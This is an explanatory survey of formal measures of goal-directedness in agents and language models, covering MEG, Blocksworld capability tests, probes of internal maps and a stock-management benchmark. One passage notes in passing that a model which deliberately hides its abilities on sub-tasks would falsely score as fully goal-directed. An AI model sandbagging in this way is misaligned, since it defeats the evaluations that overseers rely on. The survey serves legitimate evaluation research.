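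If *c* is 1,000, this limit is too close to 1 to matter. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in planning command that takes three bits, the limit would be 8/9, even if the observer had watched a chess grandmaster for a lifetime.

Orseau and colleagues respond by replacing the universal prior with a "speed prior", which gives less weight to programs that take longer to produce their output. An interpreter may be short, but planning takes time, so a device that contains an interpreter now gets less weight.

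This creates the opposite problem, that everything may now look like an agent. Some goal can be found to fit any behaviour, and the agent family is not penalised for the complexity of planning, because its definition assumes that the agent knows the best actions. As a possible remedy, they suggest giving a goal of length *ℓ* a weight of 2^−2*ℓ* instead of 2^−*ℓ*. A 20-bit goal would then have a weight of about one in a trillion instead of one in a million. They give no reason for doubling the length rather than tripling it, and their grid trials use neither prior, so those trials do not test the remedy.

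Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power, and they call the probability subjective. For a given observer, though, it is a definite number that someone else can check. Their definition allows a creature to be a believer to one observer and not to a cleverer one, which Dennett thought would be intolerable. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which also uses only outward behaviour, questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

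### Reading beliefs from a machine's states

A method that uses only behaviour cannot distinguish a planner from a machine that looks up the same actions in a table. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by finding its replies in a gigantic table, and argued that it would not be intelligent however well it talked. Many people also seem to care how a machine produces its behaviour. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, showed 198 volunteers pairs of maze-solving programs and asked which was better. When two programs behaved identically, volunteers chose the shorter one 89 per cent of the time. In other pairs, 62 per cent of choices went to the program that could solve more mazes. In a larger experiment, the figures were 66 and 62 per cent. The volunteers were judging quality, however, and might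 not have said that the better program was more purposeful.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether a machine's internal states can consistently be read as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act on probabilities because it cannot see the true state of the world. The investigator assigns a belief to each internal state of the machine and assumes a model of the world and a goal. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions. First, whenever the machine receives an input, its new state must stand for exactly the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from the old belief and that input. Second, its output must be the best action for the goal, given that belief.

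They construct an example from a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The world has two hidden states, A and B, and the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of A. Suppose this number is 0.5. According to the supposed model, the machine's next action leaves the world in A with probability 0.45. The machine then receives a signal that occurs 90 per cent of the time in A and 40 per cent of the time in B. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of A is

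(0.45 × 0.9)/(0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

The machine's own rule moves its internal state from 0.5 to 0.648. If the state moved to 0.7 instead, this interpretation of the machine's states would fail, even if the machine still chose the same action.

Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent with one another, but not true, so whether an interpretation exists depends on the machine and not on its surroundings. The test works for Scheffler's knight because the Grail has to exist only in the model that the investigator attributes to him. However, the investigator has to know how the system works inside, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. The test is also very strict. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to make mistakes, but an agent fails Biehl and Virgo's test if it updates its beliefs only roughly or sometimes chooses the second-best action, which would exclude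 almost every animal.

Yet some unpromising systems meet both conditions. One is a machine that follows a table listing the best action for every possible sequence of inputs. Its place in the table records everything it has received, so that place can stand for the correct belief. The lectern also passes. Its single state can stand for an unchanging belief, and its only output, staying put, is the best action if the goal is to stay put. Consistency alone therefore does not exclude the lectern, but Dennett's demand for extra predictive power does.

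## Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it is pursuing a given utility function. Orseau and colleagues instead compared goal-based predictions with predictions from mechanical rules. MEG measures the usefulness of Dennett's intentional stance in nats.

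### The mouse as a causal model

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese on its left or its right, each with probability one half. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then either moves towards it and gets it or moves away and doesn't.

MacDermott and colleagues describe this with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. Here the variables are the cheese's position, the mouse's move and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The position affects the move, and both affect the result. If someone picks up the mouse and carries it left, only the table for the mouse's move changes.

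The investigator then adds a hypothesis to the diagram by labelling the move as a decision and attaching a utility function to the result, for example +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. The mouse's own table for its move is its policy, and the investigator asks how well the hypothesis predicts that policy.

### What a goal predicts

We can't predict from the mouse's goal alone how often it will make mistakes. If the hypothesis allowed only perfect pursuit of the goal, one wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every achievable level of average utility, from −1 to 1 for this mouse. For each level, they take the highest-entropy policy that achieves it.

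The reason for choosing the highest-entropy policy comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued in 1957 that one should use the most uncertain distribution that fits one's assumptions, because any other adds an assumption. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so that its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A mouse that always goes towards cheese on its left, but does so only 60 per cent of the time when the cheese is on its right, also averages 0.6. But wanting cheese doesn't explain why the side should matter. The highest-entropy policy with this average utility goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 on both sides.

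When there is only one decision, these policies all have the form

*π*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(*β* E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]),

where *d* is an action, *s* is the situation, E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the average utility of that action in that situation, and the sum runs over all the available actions *d*′. The number *β* is the rationality parameter. At zero, every action is equally likely. As *β* rises, the policy chooses better actions more reliably, and when *β* is negative it favours worse ones.

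Under the formula, the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability e^*β*/(e^*β* + e^−*β*). This equals 0.8 when e^2*β* = 4, so *β* is ln 2, or about 0.69.

### The score

MEG is the accuracy of the best of these policies as a prediction of the system's behaviour, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

MEG = max E[Σ (ln *π*model(action | situation) − ln(1/*n*))].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and *n* is the number of actions available at each. The average E is over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum is over the highest-entropy policies for that goal.

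If the mouse makes one move 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, the best model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The model's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a uniform guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0.69 nats.

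| Probability of going towards the cheese | Average utility | *β* | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

The lopsided mouse also scores 0.19. Its behaviour is easier to predict than that of a mouse that errs equally on both sides, but the goal does not explain the extra predictability, so the score is no higher.

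The coin-turning machine described earlier would get the same scores as the mouse, and these happen to equal the mutual information between the coin's face and the machine's action. MEG and mutual information differ when a system's actions depend strongly on something irrelevant to the goal. If a mouse turned left or right according to the colour of a lamp that had nothing to do with the cheese, its turns would have high mutual information with the colour, but its MEG for cheese would be zero.

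### Avoidance, scale and influence

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 because the set of models includes policies that do worse than chance, and the one with *β* at minus infinity predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, and that always missing the cheese is no more accidental than always finding it. They also suggest a variant that distinguishes the two by making the score negative whenever the system does worse than a random one.

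Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged. Each policy's average utility also doubles, so the same policies have the highest entropy at each level of average utility, and the best *β* halves. The score also stays the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply every utility by −1. Multiplying by −1 turns a preference for cheese into an aversion to it, so this restates the result about avoidance.

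MEG adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what a system is pursuing from how it behaves, but avoids a common shortcut in that field: putting the utility function straight into the formula with *β* fixed at 1. With this shortcut, the average log probability for a mouse that always goes to the cheese is −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with +2 and −2. The mouse would seem more strongly directed towards the cheese even though only the units had changed.

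If the mouse cannot affect the thing it supposedly wants, its score is zero. Suppose the utility function rewards rain tomorrow. Every policy then has the same average utility, so there is only one utility level, and the highest-entropy policy at that level is to move uniformly at random. The model set therefore contains no better predictor of the mouse's behaviour than a uniform guess.

The maximum score is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, where *n* is the number of options at each, so larger problems permit higher scores. Ten perfect two-way choices can score 6.93 nats, meaning that knowing the goal predicts them 1,024 times as well as tossing a coin would. A mouse that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time needs 36 choices to reach the same score. The total therefore reflects both the number of choices and how strongly each one depends on the goal. In the band of the channel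 where 52.3 per cent of the *E. coli* moves were good, each move contributes about a thousandth of a nat if it counts as a separate choice between two directions, but all 26,303 together contribute about 27 nats.

A system reaches the maximum only if its policy is the single best or single worst one. If two of four doors lead to cheese, a mouse that always takes the same good door scores 0.69 instead of the maximum of 1.39, because knowing its goal is not enough to predict which good door it will choose.

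### Computing the score

For a series of decisions, MacDermott and colleagues use Markov decision processes, in which each new state depends only on the previous state and action. An action's value now depends on what the system will do later, so the algorithm works backwards from the last step. There, an action's value *Q* is just the average utility it brings. At any earlier step *t*,

*Q*ₜ = E[*U*ₜ + (1/*β*) ln Σ exp(*β* *Q*ₜ₊₁)],

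where the sum runs over the actions available at the next step. When *β* is large, the second term is almost exactly the value of the best next action. When *β* is smaller, the other actions count too, so a position with several good continuations is worth more than a position with one. The model policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*βQ*).

If the utility function is known, the algorithm only has to find *β*. It starts with a guess, computes the model policy for that *β*, and compares the policy's average utility with that of the real system. It then raises *β* if the real system does better and lowers it if the real system does worse. Prediction accuracy has a single peak as *β* varies, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best value.

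For the mouse that averages 0.6, one could start at *β* = 0, where the model averages 0, and repeatedly add the whole gap between the two averages to *β*. The first step gives *β* = 0.6, where the model averages 0.54. The next two steps give 0.66 and 0.68, and *β* approaches ln 2. For a perfect mouse, *β* would rise forever, although the score would settle at 0.69.

An investigator who does not know what the system is after can name a target variable and take the highest score over every utility function of that variable. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect only three utility functions (liking cheese, disliking it and indifference), and the first two always get the same score. When there are many possible states, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network to assign the utilities. Their second algorithm adjusts *β* and the network together, raising the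 utility of states that the real system visits more often than the model does and lowering the utility of those it visits less often. This search can miss the best utility function, so it gives a lower bound on the true score.

If an agent follows instructions, the target used to measure its goal-directedness needs to include the instruction. Suppose a lamp signals a trained mouse to go left or right, each half the time, and the mouse always obeys. The mouse scores zero when the target is its final position alone, because it ends up on each side equally often, but it scores 0.69 when the target also includes the lamp's signal.

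MacDermott and colleagues also allow an average over recorded runs to replace the system's policy, and call the resulting estimate unbiased. This is true for a fixed model, but the same runs also determine *β*. After a single run, some *β* fits perfectly whichever way the mouse went, so even a mouse that picks either direction with equal probability scores 0.69. This error shrinks as more runs are recorded.

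### Goals on the way to other goals

A mouse may want cheese only in order to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the score for the intermediate variables is at least as high as the score for the final target, provided the intermediates screen off the target from the decisions. Screening off means that someone who knows the intermediates learns nothing more about the target from the decisions.

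Every model available for hunger is also available for cheese. Suppose that eating the cheese ends the mouse's hunger nine times in ten, that nothing else does, and that ending hunger is worth 1. A utility function that assigns 0.9 to eating the cheese gives every policy the same average utility as the original function, so both generate the same models. The same translation works for any utility function over hunger.

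MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody has to look far into the future for evidence of a goal, since a system directed at next week's state must also be directed at tomorrow's. The theorem also means that MEG cannot show which of the two the mouse wants for its own sake. To find out, an experimenter would have to feed the mouse beforehand, as in the devaluation experiments.

The screening condition matters, as a simple example shows. A man takes an umbrella on wet days and leaves it at home on dry ones to stay comfortable. If half the days are wet, he scores 0.69 for comfort but zero for carrying an umbrella, because he carries it on half of all days. The umbrella does not screen off comfort from his decision, because comfort also depends on the rain, which influences his decision.

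### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and heads for the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind carries it one square further up than intended with probability 0.3. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for entering a cliff square and loses 1 for entering any other square.

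In one experiment, they took policies that acted at random with probability *ε* and otherwise made the best move.

| *ε* | MEG for the true reward | MEG with the utility function unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as behaviour becomes more random, as they should. But the scores for the true reward are surprisingly low even at their highest. In the other experiment, the optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8, so acting at random one time in ten seems to have removed most of the score.

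How the models make mistakes probably explains much of this. A maximum-entropy policy with a single *β* makes a mistake less often when it would lose more utility, whereas a policy that occasionally acts at random is as likely to do so beside the cliff as anywhere else. Suppose that a mouse makes two choices a day and gets each right 95 per cent of the time. If both mistakes lose the same amount of utility, it scores 0.99. If one loses ten times as much, it scores only 0.64, because an animal that cared about the difference would have been more careful with the choice that had more at stake. When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm can choose one that makes the losses more nearly equal, which would help to explain the much higher scores in the right-hand column. Orseau and colleagues assumed agents that err at a constant rate, so their method would fit these policies well.

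The other experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier by enlarging it.

| Length of goal region in squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG with the utility function unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls from 37.8 to 16.8 and then rises slightly. MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall this way: more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of trying. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal region, so its behaviour looks like the pursuit of those few squares, which is a harder goal. In the first row, the search over utility functions found none as good as the true reward, which illustrates that the search gives only a lower bound.

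### What the calculation needs

The algorithms do not require a complete causal diagram, but the investigator must be able to run different policies in the system's environment and observe the results. Recordings, like those of the bacteria in the channel, are enough only if the investigator can also simulate the channel. The experiments used a grid of 40 squares and ran on a laptop, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may become intractable in large environments.

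The score also applies only to the circumstances in which the investigator measured it. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse whose stiff leg makes it turn right every time scores 0.69 for cheese. If someone starts moving the cheese from side to side, the mouse's score drops to zero. Kenton and colleagues' test, which relies on such changes, would reveal that the mouse turns right wherever the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG under such changes as well, but leave this to future work. They also point out that two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different places.

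"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also argues that MEG has advantages over the earlier test by Kenton and colleagues. MEG gives a degree instead of a yes or no, and it doesn't require someone to label certain variables as mechanisms. Those labels can change the earlier test's result. In the mouse example, its algorithm finds an agent with the labels but not without them, although both diagrams describe the same mouse.

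But beating chance is an easy standard. The ball in syrup, which had perfect persistence and plasticity, also gets the maximum MEG if an observer treats its direction of travel as a choice between left and right and assigns higher utility to lower positions. MEG does not compare this prediction with one based on gravity, though an investigator could add that comparison with a family of devices like that of Orseau and colleagues.

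### No cheese, a stone, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard offer four cases that are meant to cause trouble for the definition.

In one example, Rajcic and Søgaard consider a grid with no cheese. They argue that every strategy is then equally good, so wandering at random cannot be distinguished from pursuing cheese, and any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But the definition gives every mouse a score of zero, because all policies have equal utility when none can obtain cheese, which leaves the uniform policy as the only model. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true only in the sense that assuming the goal does not improve predictions of any of them.

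The case does show that MEG's definition is too strict, rather than too permissive, about agents that seek something that isn't there. A mouse that searches the whole empty grid because it expects cheese also scores zero, and so does Scheffler's knight, since no route leads to the Grail. MEG calculates utilities from the actual results of actions, whereas Biehl and Virgo's test uses the world the investigator thinks the system believes in.

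The stone cannot move, so all its behaviour is trivially optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may not be a problem for MEG, and it isn't if the model gives the stone only one option, because ln 1 = 0. But an observer could list "left", "right" and "stay" as options, reasoning that someone could push the stone. If cheese lies to one side, a stone that always stays scores ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 for reliably failing to reach it, which would count as avoidance under the signed variant. An investigator therefore has to justify the list of options before computing MEG.

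In the third case, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the result about influence covers this, because one could draw an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and from there to utility. With those arrows, the result as stated does not apply, but its proof requires only that all policies have the same average utility. That is still true, so the score for reaching the black hole is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that a measure like the one in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which accounts for what a system is able to do, could handle the stone and the black hole, but MEG already gives zero for both as they describe them.

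The paper's example of two mice poses a more serious problem. The mice decide simultaneously, and each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. Each mouse's decision therefore depends on the other's, which creates a loop. A causal Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so the definition does not apply.

Splitting the chase into time steps removes the loop, since each mouse can respond only to what the other has just done. An investigator could then treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment and compute a score. But the calculation compares policies the first mouse might have followed, and a clever rival would have responded differently to each. If the first mouse sometimes bluffs by walking away from the cheese, the value of the bluff depends on how the rival interprets it. Game theory can calculate such mutual responses, though Rajcic and Søgaard note that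 the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The example therefore shows that MEG does not cover rivals who adapt to each other, but it does not show that MEG gives a wrong score where it applies.

### Groups, and goals inside a model

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use diagrams that do allow agents' policies to depend on one another. They study when a group behaves like a single agent, which they say MEG and similar measures do not formally consider. Their criterion is also predictive, in that a group is a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes.

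One simulation had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. The citizens' preferences were then changed, and the new pollution levels were predicted by treating each country as one agent with one utility function. When the median vote decided, the prediction error was 88.6 per cent lower than that of a forecast of no change. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, it was 95 per cent lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, treating countries as agents made the predictions 9.3 per cent worse. The simulation does not compute MEG, but it applies the same idea of attributing a goal to something only to the extent that doing so improves predictions over a baseline.

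*The Veto Variable* (2026), which concerns people's power to override AI systems, uses MacDermott and colleagues' work to define the goal-directedness it assumes in such systems. It cautions that a good fit shows that behaviour approximately maximises some function, not that the function is the agent's own. The theorem about intermediate goals supports this caution, since the goal of getting cheese can fit the mouse's behaviour as well as the goal of relieving hunger.

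Other researchers have also started to look inside the system, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to cross a grid to a goal square one move at a time, and compared its moves with optimal moves instead of computing MEG. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves led towards the key. A maximum-entropy model of an agent that values only reaching the goal square would not predict this pattern, so an investigator would have to include the key in the utility function to find it.

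Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This suggests that a fairer measure for systems with a mistaken picture of the world would score their actions against the world as they represent it. A model that headed for the wrong square because its map was wrong would then no longer appear indifferent to the goal.

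## Separating willingness from ability in AI models

A system can pursue a goal and still do badly for reasons other than a wrong map. A mouse with a blocked nose wants cheese just as much as before, but if it can't tell which side the cheese is on, it goes the right way half the time and has a MEG of zero. Devaluation tests avoid this problem in animals by changing the value of an outcome without changing the animal's abilities. With language models, researchers have more often measured the abilities separately and then assessed how fully the model uses them.

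### Comparing a model with itself

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the capabilities it has towards a goal it has been given. Their score is

GD = (actual − random)/(full use − random).

Here "actual" is the model's average performance on a task, "random" is the average for a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and "full use" is the best average that a policy with the same relevant capabilities could reach. A model scores 0 if it does no better than random and 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities. A score above 1 would mean the investigator had misjudged those capabilities.

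The formula has the same form as Lee and McShea's measure of persistence, except that the maximum in GD is the best this particular model could do, rather than a perfect record.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high, using an unreliable ruler. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 16 centimetres on average, and the best tower is 18. One model measures well enough, when measuring is its only task, that its towers should average 17.8 centimetres, but they actually average 17.2. Its score is its actual gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. Another model measures badly and could average only 17 even if it used its full ability. If it does average 17, it scores 1, although its towers are shorter than the first model's.

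Everitt and colleagues use simulation to estimate the full-use figure, the tower height the model should achieve if it measures as carefully as it can. They first ask the model to estimate the height of a single block many times and record its errors. In each simulation, they take a set of blocks, add a randomly drawn error to each true height, pick the two blocks that now look tallest and add up their true heights. The full-use figure is the average of these totals over 10,000 simulations.

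### Four tasks with blocks

The experiments took place in Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that a model moves by typing commands. Each task had three to five blocks, between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block's height any number of times, and the readings had a standard deviation of 10 per cent.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
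| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, while some commands misfire and passages from Wikipedia interrupt | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
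| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and the data do not show clearly whether they scored below it on the two tasks that involved measuring. The results exclude models trained to reason at length before answering, because these models often made up the table's replies.

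The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights to build a tower than when it only had to report a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. One measurement was 11.32 centimetres, at least 1.3 centimetres too high, because no block was taller than 10 centimetres.

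The scores compared each model's performance with what its separate abilities predicted. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they did no better than the others on the whole task, even though they could build a specified arrangement almost without error when they had nothing else to do.

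The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The ranking stayed similar when a 15-block tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues suggest that goal-directedness is partly a stable trait of a model. They also counted how many readings a model took before stopping on its own. But weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, so a high count could reflect something closer to habit than diligence.

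Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly better towers when urged to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what full use of its abilities would achieve. The discouraging prompt resembles devaluation, but its effect is ambiguous, because a model that puts in less effort after being told that the answer doesn't matter may be doing just what the user wants.

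### When the parts do not add up

The method assumes that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. If the first model in the example were also careless when estimating single heights, its predicted average might drop from 17.8 to 17.2, and its score would rise to 1 even though its towers had not changed. A model that makes equally little effort on every task therefore appears fully committed, as does one that deliberately hides its abilities in the small tasks.

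An agent can have every skill a task requires and still be unable to combine them. A cook, for example, may be able to make each of four dishes but not have them all ready at once. Everitt and colleagues read the models' logs and found that the models nearly always knew which steps to take, although they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. To test whether long conversations degrade performance, the researchers led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when given the whole task at once, so length probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. But because the researchers chose each next step, the result doesn't rule out a difficulty with coordination.

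### Policies that suit many goals

Everitt's score needs a stated task, but an early proposal by Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, does not. They ask whether a policy is near-optimal for many reward functions, particularly sparse ones, which reward only a few situations and so require planning ahead. One version of their score is a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability of getting the policy by drawing a sparse reward function at random and working out a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting the same policy by drawing one at random.

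In a simple example, a system moves left or right along a row of three squares with a wall at each end, and stays put if it pushes against a wall. A policy fixes one move for each square, so there are eight policies. One square, chosen at random, carries a reward for being there. "Always go right" is the only best policy when the right-hand square has the reward, so its probability is 1/3 by the first method and 1/8 by the second, which gives a score of 2.67. A policy that goes left from the left-hand square and right from the other two is never the best, so it scores 0. The toy car with locked wheels would also score 2.67, at least while it faces right.

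For larger cases, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a policy came from the first method, and use *p*/(1 − *p*) as the score. In randomly generated environments with ten states, policies with higher scores made fewer moves that led nowhere and kept more states reachable.

Xu and Rivera also tried a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies to predict one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each passage and others to predict every token. A classifier given the copies' internal activity could distinguish the two groups, even on a different set of maths problems, and it scored copies trained on ten tokens between them. Xu and Rivera call this evidence preliminary. It shows that a classifier can detect how a model was trained, but predicting one token is not obviously more like pursuing a distant goal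 than predicting all of them. The score also doesn't separate willingness from ability, because a planner that makes little effort and one that plans badly may follow the same policy.

### Behaviour and inner maps

In February 2026, Arghal and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's moves with the real grid and with the model's own map of it. They first examined behaviour alone, on grids 7 to 15 squares wide. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floors to 66.6 per cent in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which counts against a simple preference for one direction. When the model needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal in every run. But when two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the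 key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

The small network that decoded the map, called a probe, identified roughly 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Judged against the decoded maps, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

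The model's behaviour only partly matches the maps. About 87 per cent of its moves were optimal on the real grid, a better fit than the map it was supposedly following. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single best guess. Allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal raised the fit above that of the real grid, but it also made more moves count as optimal. The 57.9 per cent figure also needs a chance baseline, because two of the four moves on an open floor usually lead towards the goal. Some mistakes would therefore count as optimal by chance on a map with the goal in the wrong place.

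In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a follow-up with the same model, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) try to separate the model's beliefs, values and actions. They decode its beliefs with probes and infer its values from its moves. The gap is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model makes, both calculated from those beliefs and values. Suppose the decoded belief gives an 80 per cent chance that going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0, and a 20 per cent chance of the reverse. Going right is then worth 0.8 on average and going left 0.2, so a model that goes left has a gap of 0.6.

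Over 3,194 decisions, the gap between the model's moves and its inferred values averaged 0.47 when it had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The gap narrowed even though the decoded map became less accurate. On states that the probe had not trained on, it picked the model's correct square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards.

The inferred values are the least reliable part of this result. They predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards. A random guess among four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. Some of the early gap may therefore reflect a bad estimate of what the model values. Three failures are easier to interpret, because in each the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and walked into it anyway.

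Neither team could easily steer the model through its internal activity. Arghal and colleagues changed its moves only when they edited every layer at once. When Okcu and colleagues added a pattern associated with a chosen move, the model made that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than with a random pattern. They had far more success changing the model's written reasoning. Given reasoning copied from a different decision, the model favoured that decision's move with a probability of 0.60 to 0.67. A probe can evidently detect information that has little effect on behaviour, at least where these teams intervened.

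### Reading weights instead of activity

Rajcic and Søgaard report a more complete failure to detect a network's goal from its weights, the numbers set by training. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier could identify a network's task from its weights better than chance. The researchers accept that their choice of classifier may be to blame, but they favour the explanation that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that the goal leaves no recognisable pattern in them.

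This doesn't contradict the grid experiments, which used activity rather than weights. Weights stay fixed after training, while activity is what they produce from a particular input. The goal's position on a particular grid arrives with the prompt, so it cannot be in the weights. Raw weights are also hard to interpret, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, reorders the list of weights without changing any output. An investigator could probably identify the task much more easily by giving each network a few points and seeing how it sorts them. Since these networks only sorted points, the experiment provides little evidence about systems that act over many steps to bring about an outcome.

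### Knowing and doing in newer models

Tests on models released in 2026 mostly compare what a model recognises with how it responds. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, July 2026), four models managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week, the model read reports, wrote down what it thought was happening and placed an order. It had to infer hidden problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier.

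The skill score is 0 for a simple reordering rule that ignores all signs of trouble and 1 for a program that receives the same reports as the model and updates its probabilities using Bayes' theorem. In one run, the rule's costs were $9,101, the program's averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5's were $8,539, so Claude saved $562 of a possible $2,169 and scored 0.26.

| Model, July 2026 | Hidden problems it named | Average skill score |
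|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models detected trouble about equally well, but two of them scored worse on average than a rule that did not detect it at all. Models reacted both too little and too much. During a long port blockage, Claude Sonnet 5 had been out of stock for two weeks and still ordered nothing, because it was counting on 104 units stuck behind the blockage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with so many extra orders and fees that the response cost more than it saved.

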